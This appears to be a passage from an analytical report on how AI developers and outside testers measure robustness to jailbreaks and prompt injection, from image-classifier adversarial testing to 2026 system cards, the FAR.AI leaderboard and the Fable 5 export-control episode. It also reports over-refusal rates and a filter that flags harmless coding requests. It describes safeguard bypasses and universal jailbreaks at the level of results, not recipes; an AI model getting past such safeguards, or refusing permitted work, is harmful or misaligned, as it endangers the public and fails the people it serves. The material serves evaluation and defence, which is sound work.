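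Their own measure is easier to interpret. An image passes if the classifier labels it correctly under at least a set share of random changes, such as 99%. They trained a classifier for this goal and compared it with others on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Images that pass at 99% | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
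| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Robey and colleagues' classifier has the best score on the new measure and keeps nearly all its ordinary accuracy, but an attacker defeats it almost every time. In a simplified mathematical setting, they prove that the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero in high dimensions if the classifier may fail on some fixed share of changes, however tiny. The loss doesn't shrink if the classifier must withstand every change. Accuracy is lost mainly by protecting against very rare changes, which are the ones an attacker looks for, and this explains both results.

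This kind of measure suits accidental damage, such as noise from a low-quality camera, but it is a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Expected shortfall has the same problem if testers calculate it over random variations. A harmful phrasing that makes up a millionth of all phrasings is only a ten-thousandth of the worst 1%, so it would barely change the figure.

### Language models and the return of the fixed test

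When researchers turned to jailbreaks and prompt injection, many went back to testing defences against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeated the 2018 exercise on 12 defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

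Two defenses that add text to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task had attack success rates as low as 1% on a fixed benchmark but above 95% under adaptive attack. For a third defense, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Among four filters that screen text for attacks, the most resistant let 71% of attacks through.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, the attackers together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. In image research, inexpensive automated attacks had easily outperformed human attackers. Getting a good worst-case figure for a language model may therefore require skilled human labour, which is much harder to standardise.

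The defences may still be useful despite these results. The attackers had generous computing resources, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. A defence that raised the cost of a successful attack from a few dollars to several thousand could still score close to 100% failure. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop unsophisticated attackers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the defences it tested had almost no robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but it also cautions that this doesn't show they are useless in practice.

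Smaller gaps have appeared in 2026. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rate of the best attack on each defence for one small model, and got 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), letting the attacker retry raised the attack success rate by 8 to 40 percentage points across four defences and two models. Defences may have improved since 2025, but these attackers may also have been weaker than Nasr's, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

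A few defences have held, mostly ones that don't depend on the model's own judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A separate program that checked each answer before the user saw it prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, checking for a known secret is much easier than recognising dangerous advice, so this success may not carry over to jailbreaks.

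*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested another defence that works outside the model. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for standard attacks. An adaptive attacker could always fall back on the standard attack, so the lower rate suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. The paper warns that the 2.6% figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

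### Where the effort went

Worst-case scores seem to have directed effort in image research. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by around 2020. Adversarial training, which optimises the score almost directly, became the most widely studied kind of defence, and the top score rose by 28 points. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports its gains on the same image collections with the same suite of attacks, and treats a modest loss of ordinary accuracy as acceptable. Some of this work might have happened anyway because the problem is mathematically attractive, and there is no comparable field without such a score to check against.

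But researchers focused on the threat specified in the formula. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the limit on small changes, including Goodfellow, had meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score. They hoped that solutions would also work against other threats, but these mostly did not. Athalye and colleagues also note that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against others. The carmakers who strengthened only the driver's side had responded to their test similarly.

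Nobody has written down an equivalent of Δ for language models. An attacker may reword a request in any way that keeps its purpose, so there is no agreed set of changes to search and no standard attack that takes little compute to run. That may be why researchers returned to fixed lists so readily. Work that raises scores on these lists often does little to stop a real attacker. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that a detector scoring 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder to evade. Norms are shifting again, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) now calls adaptive testing "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". But without a shared definition of the attacker, each team still chooses how hard to attack its own defence.

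## Which refusal and jailbreak figures have labs published?

Image researchers shared a definition of the attacker, whereas AI developers choose their own tests for each system card and replace them when they become too easy for newer models. OpenAI usually explains why it has dropped a test, so its cards show fairly clearly how the published figures have changed.

### Refusal tests near their ceiling

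OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) compared o3 and o4-mini with an older model, o1, on two sets of harmful requests. The metric was the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's content policy. This differs slightly from a refusal rate, because a model can also pass by giving a harmless answer. On the standard set, o3 scored at least 98% in all 13 categories. It also complied with 84% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which implies an over-refusal rate of 16%.

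OpenAI wrote the other set to be harder. Both o3 and o1 scored 0.92 on it overall, and OpenAI described them as roughly on par, but their failure rates differed in some categories. The failure rate for o3 was 18% on threatening hate speech, against 9% for o1, and zero on instructions for self-harm, against 15% for o1.

In the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI called the standard set "relatively saturated" and planned to stop publishing it. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of longer conversations modelled on real use and chosen to be difficult. On threatening hate speech, o4-mini scored 0.99 on the standard set, 0.82 on the harder set and 0.724 on the Production Benchmarks. Updates to the model or the grader may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the prompts.

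### Jailbreak scores

OpenAI's jailbreak figures began closer to a worst case, moved towards an average and then moved back. The early figures came from StrongReject, an academic benchmark that combines harmful requests with common jailbreaks. In its system card for o1, OpenAI scored each prompt against only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks, which is an expected shortfall calculated for each prompt.

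The o3 card instead reported the plain share of safe responses, which was 0.97 for both o3 and o1. The two methods can give very different results. If 18 of a test's 20 jailbreaks never work and two always do, the model would score 0.90 on the plain measure and zero on the most effective tenth of jailbreaks.

GPT-5's reasoning model scored between 0.995 and 0.999 in StrongReject's four categories. The faster model in the same product did worse, failing on 6.6% of prompts about non-violent crime, compared with 0.5% for the reasoning model. These scores cover only known jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks on other defences showed that such scores can be a poor guide to performance against new ones.

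Before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI replaced StrongReject with attackers that adapt over the course of a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents the result as a "worst-case defender success rate" but gives no formula, and neither does the GPT-5.5 card. The explanation came in September, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An attacker gets a budget of *n* attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help on all of them. If OpenAI averages this over *N* harmful goals, the formula is:

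worst-case defender success = (1/*N*) Σᵢ min over *j* ≤ *n* of *s(i,j)*

Here *s(i,j)* is 1 if the model stays safe on attempt *j* at goal *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. The result is one minus the attack success rate within *n* attempts, so plotting it against *n* gives an upside-down attempt curve. OpenAI also says that more harmful answers receive worse scores, but doesn't explain how it converts those scores into success or failure.

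This rate takes the worst case over attempts for each goal, then averages over goals. A model that always resisted requests about violence and always gave in to requests about hacking could score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. The rate also depends on OpenAI's own attackers. For Astra, the company used attackers that had not been used in training and differed considerably from those that had, which makes the test more informative about new jailbreaks.

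The Astra card also reports the share of prompts that the model refuses in a fixed set of jailbreaks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledges that its attacker models wrote these prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which were therefore bound to do badly. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but such gaps may overstate how much harder Astra is to break with a new attack. As a partial check, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

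OpenAI ran both of Astra's jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the finished product. The results help show whether the model itself has improved, but a user would normally have to get past the filters too.

### Estimates from ordinary traffic

The GPT-5.4 card introduced an average-case rate alongside the new worst-case rate. OpenAI took a representative sample of conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and used an automated grader to label the results. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 466 violations per million outputs.

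The same method gives an estimate of 0.056% for GPT-5.5, or 560,000 potential violations per billion turns. The model's failure rate on the difficult harassment prompts in the Production Benchmarks was more than 300 times as high.

The two measures also moved in opposite directions between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The traffic estimate for harassment rose by about a fifth, while the failure rate on the difficult prompts fell from 21.0% to 17.8%. The rise in the traffic estimate may not reflect a real change in everyday behaviour, because OpenAI drew the conversations from a different model's traffic each time and describes the method as experimental, with "sometimes significant biases". Still, it would be unwise to infer one measure from the other.

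Replaying old conversations also leaves out much of what an attacker does, because the new model writes only the last reply and nobody can rephrase a request after it refuses. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to check for large deteriorations before release, and an average over traffic is suitable for that. It expects lower rates in the real product because other safeguards would catch some violations.

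The Astra card's section on harmful requests no longer includes these estimates. It gives results on difficult prompts, with a warning that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI still simulates ordinary use to look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as exceeding its permissions. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol at severity 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI's tables of harmful requests have no severity scale, so an insult and a serious threat can count equally.

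Since early 2026, OpenAI has tested mental-health conversations with simulated users who react to each answer. It checks every reply but publishes an average, the share of replies that are safe. A conversation with 19 safe replies and one dangerous one would therefore score 95%.

### Nine categories across four models

The GPT-5.5 card reports scores for four successive models on the same nine categories, which allows a simple check for neglect. Each score is the share of responses that did not violate policy. The categories are ordered from GPT-5.1's weakest to its strongest, and the last row is the unweighted mean.

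| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Violence | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.941 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.979 |
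| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| Mean | 0.893 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.918 |

Harassment was the weakest category for all four OpenAI models, but its score rose by 11.6 points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, while the mean across all nine categories rose by 2.5. This suggests that OpenAI did not simply neglect its weakest category. Harassment accounts for about half of the net gain. The combined gain in the four categories where GPT-5.1 was weakest was larger than the net gain, because the other five fell slightly on balance. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the mean fell while harassment improved a little.

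The GPT-5 card contains more direct evidence that OpenAI responds to weak categories. The faster GPT-5 model did significantly worse than its predecessor on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and OpenAI promised improvements, particularly in those two categories. Publishing results by category made the promise easier to check, though OpenAI could have decided to make the improvements based on private results.

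However, a developer that cared only about the average could have produced the same pattern. GPT-5.1 failed on 29% of harassment prompts and 1% of prompts about non-violent crime, so harassment offered far more failures to remove. In the two-domain example, the developer neglected the rare domain because it supplied only 1% of the prompts. When nine categories have equal weight in the average, a developer doesn't have that reason to neglect any of them. A developer trying to improve the average may even focus on its worst category, provided that the failures there are reasonably easy to fix.

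The test could also exaggerate progress because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models were handling badly. A new model can do better on such cases without being safer overall. If two models each failed on a random 10% of all prompts, a test made entirely of the older model's failures would score that model at zero and the newer one at about 90%, although they are equally safe. The effect on OpenAI's test should be weaker, since models from one company tend to share weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't identify which models' failures it used, so the size of the effect is unknown.

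Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. OpenAI considers most of the declines between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 statistically insignificant, and it doesn't give the number of prompts per category in the table. In the o3 card, o4-mini scored 0.93 on extremist propaganda because it mishandled two prompts out of 30. GPT-5.5's hate score fell because of requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows. Without the hate category, the mean would have fallen less between the last two models than it does in the table, from 0.935 to 0.924.

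The most important limitation is that an average is unlikely to hide failures on harassment, which is common and usually does far less harm per instance than help with a weapon. In the example of the invented developer, a team judged on its traffic average would fix harassment first. The table is evidence that OpenAI didn't neglect the weakest category it chose to list, but none of the nine categories is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, so the table can't show whether OpenAI neglected those.

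### Two measures of prompt injection

Prompt-injection tests have changed in similar ways. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI used test cases from the same data it had used to train the model, and warned that the results did not show how well the model would handle new attacks. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its older tests because recent models scored too close to perfect.

The Astra card replaced them with an average and an attempt-based figure. On OpenAI's internal test of hidden instructions, the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth. On 1,810 attacks curated by Gray Swan, the chance that an attack succeeded at least once within 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a third as high.

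Allowing more attempts explains little of this difference. If every attempt in the internal test had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the failure rates within 15 attempts would have been about 44% and 3%, still a large reduction. Differences between the attacks are a more likely explanation. OpenAI used its own automated attacker in both training and the internal test, so Astra may have improved most against attacks of that kind. A reader who saw only the internal average would overestimate the improvement against other people's attacks.

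Two Gray Swan tests can give different results for the same model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports a 20.0% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% in the other test, which used a larger set of attacks. Results for the same number of attempts therefore aren't necessarily comparable.

### Anthropic's choices

Anthropic was publishing prompt-injection rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It has continued to use averages for ordinary harmful requests. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of these requests, 1.4 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate therefore nearly tripled, from roughly 0.8% to 2.2%.

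The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports separate results for single harmful requests, harmless requests and longer conversations, and also covers child safety, self-harm and eating disorders. Anthropic ran its standard tests on Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, which responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results. As with OpenAI's tests, these averages come from a less protected system than most people use.

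In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its safeguard filters would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is a useful guide to how often customers will notice the filters, but it isn't an over-refusal rate, because it combines harmless requests blocked by mistake with harmful ones blocked correctly.

Fable 5 returned in July 2026, after a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter blocked that jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers one known attack after Anthropic had fixed the weakness. It shows that the fix worked, but the strongest remaining attack may be a different one.

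A figure can also lose its conditions when others repeat it. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the Fable 5 card, lists a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt injection in coding beside "200 attempts/scenario", but doesn't specify whether 0.41% is the share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is the share of attempts, and every attempt was equally likely to succeed, attackers would have succeeded in 56% of the scenarios within 200 attempts, compared with fewer than one in 200 if it is the share of scenarios.

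Anthropic's newest card, from November 2026, keeps the same broad structure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card section by section, and the review's headings still separate "Safeguards and Harmlessness" from prompt injection in agents.

### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an association that develops industry benchmarks, has proposed measuring the damage that attacks do. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, test a model on harmful prompts, apply publicly known jailbreaks to those prompts and test it again. They define the resilience gap as:

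resilience gap = share of safe responses without attacks − share of safe responses under attack

If a model responds safely to 99% of plain prompts and 90% of jailbroken ones, its gap is nine percentage points. The researchers calculate the gap overall and for each type of hazard. They suggest that a company set a maximum gap for each hazard before releasing a model, which would keep a strong average from hiding poor performance on one hazard.

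Subtracting the two rates cancels much of the error from an AI grader's false alarms. Suppose a grader correctly flags 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If attacks raise the true failure rate from 2% to 12%, the measured rates will be 6.8% and 15.8%. Both are too high, but the measured gap of nine points is close to the real gap of ten. This depends on the grader having the same error rates in both tests, and jailbroken answers may be harder to judge.

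The gap can also make a bad model look good. A model that is safe on 80% of plain prompts and 76% of jailbroken ones has a gap of only four points, although it is less safe than the first model in both tests. A developer could reduce the gap by making its model worse at refusing plain requests. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing a grade for each test alongside the gap.

Their benchmark was a draft and could put little pressure on any developer. It covered only open-weight models and left out their names, in line with MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks. It also used only widely known jailbreaks. Its score averages over these attacks, so, like StrongReject's plain score, it can miss the strongest one.

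### A mixture of averages and worst cases

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish both average-case and worst-case figures. Their jailbreak and prompt-injection results increasingly account for how many attempts the attacker gets. Their results for harmful requests without a jailbreak are still mostly averages, although OpenAI now uses harder prompts, which lower the scores.

This division makes some sense. Someone seeking help with a weapon is likely to keep trying, and OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set concentrates on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Averages are more informative about common requests that people make once. But the attempt-based jailbreak rate can still hide a subject where the model is weak, and the category tables don't show what happens when an attacker persists. A table of success rates for each subject after different numbers of attempts would show both.

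Readers also can't track one measure across many models. OpenAI advises against comparing Astra's refusal scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and prompts have changed. Comparisons within one table are safer, but they go back only a few models. OpenAI has since published an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Its *Deployment safety* page lists these separately, so even one family's results are spread over several documents.

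It is also unclear which of these numbers, if any, is the headline figure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" without giving a rate. The opening summary of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card also describes the refusal results in words rather than numbers. The models of incentives assumed that outsiders reward a developer for one published score, which fits a public leaderboard better than a 200-page card with dozens of scores. Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers may also report differently, so we can't generalize from OpenAI and Anthropic to the whole industry.

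## Do labs put their effort where worst cases are tested?

Outside testers have searched hardest for worst cases in biological weapons and hacking. If such testing leads developers to put more effort into a subject, their safeguards should be strongest in these two. They probably are for the best-defended models, but the reasons could have little to do with testing, and developers seldom publish what they spend on each subject.

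### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, has tested more than 30 leading models. Its red-teamers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried, so they also record how long each system takes to break. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about this work, compares two models released six months apart. The earlier model took about 10 minutes to break, using an attack that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours.

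AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the increase at about 40 times and says the testers were seeking help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

Davies also compared safeguards within a single model. Those against biological misuse took about five hours to break, while those against other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. Davies attributes the difference to deliberate work on a narrow set of dangerous requests. In the two-domain example, a developer judged on its average put nearly nine-tenths of its effort into the common domain, whereas this model's developer seems to have focused on the rarer one.

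Another possible explanation is that models get harder to break as they get more capable. Davies tested this with results from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, comparing each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so capability is unlikely to explain a fortyfold gain within six months. This doesn't show that investment explains the rest of the variation, some of which must be noise, but Davies' team had worked with the developers and seen them add filters and extra training.

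The timings are imperfect evidence of effort because they measure how strong the safeguards are, and a developer could get stronger safeguards in biology for the same effort if biology were easier to defend. It may well be, since few ordinary users need instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, whereas a scam email looks much like a legitimate one.

The 10-minute result also relied on an attack that other people had found and published before AISI started timing. Blocking that attack alone could have raised the time considerably. AISI's summary doesn't name the two models, so part of the increase might reflect a difference between companies. Such differences can be large. Among the latest models from different providers, Davies' team broke some in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours. Davies calls time a rough metric and expects attackers to keep improving too. The two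 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the measured times are out of date.

Davies' team at AISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its filters. The team reported attacks and helped fix the vulnerabilities they exposed. Worst-case testing can therefore directly improve safeguards, even if nobody publishes the results.

### The same attacks on four developers' models

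FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, allows a fairer comparison between companies because every model faced the same attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,500 attacks that combine publicly known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

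If an attack passed two smaller screening rounds, the testers tried it on all 72 requests in a domain. They counted it as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%). The testers used the companies' commercial interfaces, so an attack had to get past any filters as well as the model's own training.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
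|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in hacking alone. The overall cost can be higher than the cost for a single domain because it counts each attack only once, even if the attack works in several domains.

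The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work, so an attacker choosing at random would need more than 300 tries on average. The dollar figures are based on FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

The test also left out adaptive attackers, who learn from refusals. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that it was deliberately not the hardest test possible. AISI, which does use adaptive attacks, had broken every model it tried, so the two zeros may reflect FAR.AI's choice of attacks as much as the models' robustness.

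A zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in hacking, because the AI grader missed a larger share of the real successes there. When Timm and colleagues checked the grader against human labels, it had missed 23.6% of real successes overall, about a third of those in biology, and 11.4% of those in hacking. If it missed a third of successes on every attack, a biology attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and fail to count as universal. The errors can't have been that uniform, because ten attacks on an earlier model, Grok 4.3, did count as universal in biology.

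The comparison between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 is the most direct evidence of where effort went. Expert attacks found ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the testers found about as many as before or more. If xAI worked on its safeguards between the two versions, it seems to have worked on biology. FAR.AI's leaderboard can't have been the reason, because the testers had finished with both models by mid-July and didn't publish until July 29.

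Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also withstood every attack. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore built safeguards strong enough for this test before the leaderboard existed. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences.

A later FAR.AI test shows that a good refusal rate can reveal little about a model's resistance to jailbreaks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly and up to 99.4% when they used one reusable jailbreak. Moonshot had evidently trained the model to refuse but hadn't protected it against that attack.

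### Whether Google and xAI responded

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its results before publishing, so Google and xAI had both the information and a public embarrassment to respond to. There is little evidence that they responded.

In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon for chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's model was still about two to four times as likely to break. This gap looks much smaller than FAR.AI's hundreds of universal jailbreaks against none, but it doesn't show that Google improved, because the two tests count different things. A model could fail on 6% of attempts without having any universal jailbreak. Showing improvement would require running the same attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4.

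xAI has since explained its priorities in biology. In a post about scientific uses of Grok that accompanied material on Grok 4.6, xAI wrote that refusing routine biological work hampers outbreak detection and other critical work, and that it considers this risk as serious as helping someone malicious. A company with that view might reasonably accept weaker safeguards. But it would be expected to accept them in biology above all, and biology was the one domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5. The policy may be newer than the model, or xAI may have found a way to block attacks without refusing much legitimate work.

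### How GPT-5.6 Sol could fail one test and pass another

OpenAI's figures for hacking seem to conflict with FAR.AI's. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Yet Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, including those aimed at hacking.

The results probably differ mostly because OpenAI tested the model without its filters, while FAR.AI tested the finished product. OpenAI wrote that it had significantly strengthened the safeguards around the model for GPT-5.6, adding classifiers that monitor activity inside the model and improving protection against universal jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming. If the filters caught 90% of Sol's harmful answers, a 41% failure rate would fall to about 4%.

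Whether an attack counts as a universal jailbreak also depends on the threshold. FAR.AI's is 75% of requests, so an attack that succeeded on 41% would fall well short, even with no filters. Every attack on a model could succeed 70% of the time, and the model would still have no universal jailbreak by that definition.

For Astra, OpenAI worked on the inner layer, training the model itself to refuse more reliably. So in both releases, OpenAI put substantial effort into a subject that outsiders were testing for worst cases. But the reason OpenAI gives for the work is its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards before release as a model's capabilities grow. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" capability in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since.

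Astra was the first model to reach the next level, "Critical". With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. In an earlier announcement about the assessment, OpenAI wrote that it had "accordingly" scaled up testing of its safeguards. On this account, reaching the capability threshold led to both the safety effort and the worst-case testing.

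### Fable 5 before and after the export controls

The best-documented shift of effort happened at Anthropic. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

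This is direct evidence about effort, unlike a break time or a refusal rate. It also shows that Anthropic moved people from other work, though the company doesn't say which teams lost people or what work those teams put aside.

Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, then found a way past the safeguards. With their method, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, Fortune (2026) reported.

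White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

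The ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Because the company couldn't reliably check customers' nationalities, it cut off everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) recorded losing access at 9:59 that evening, about four and a half hours after Anthropic said it had received the order.

### The argument over severity

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave access to no special capabilities. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic said that no company could prevent every narrow one. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic also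 warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

Some outside cybersecurity specialists supported part of this argument. They wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same issue, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Officials believed Anthropic had released a dangerous model knowing that someone might get past its safeguards. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company "took the wrong fork" at every opportunity, and officials also accused it of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first refused to treat the bypass as a real problem. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, and a person close to the company denied that it had refused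 to fix anything.

Accounts of the final hours differ too. A White House official described the export controls as a last resort after hours of begging. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reported that the NSA's review had left officials feeling they had "proof".

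The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's researchers hadn't obtained any dangerous new capability. But it is weaker evidence about whether a more determined attacker could go further with the same method, which seems to be what worried the NSA. The government gave no technical details in its letter, and Anthropic said that officials had offered it only verbal evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the worry was justified.

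The government may have had reasons besides the bypass. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations. But Axios reported that a couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls because a foreign company it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon that year, although a White House official said the dispute was unrelated.

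### The fix and its cost

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, found its changes insufficient and prompted further ones. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the government wanted this particular bypass closed however strong the other safeguards were.

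The resulting filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

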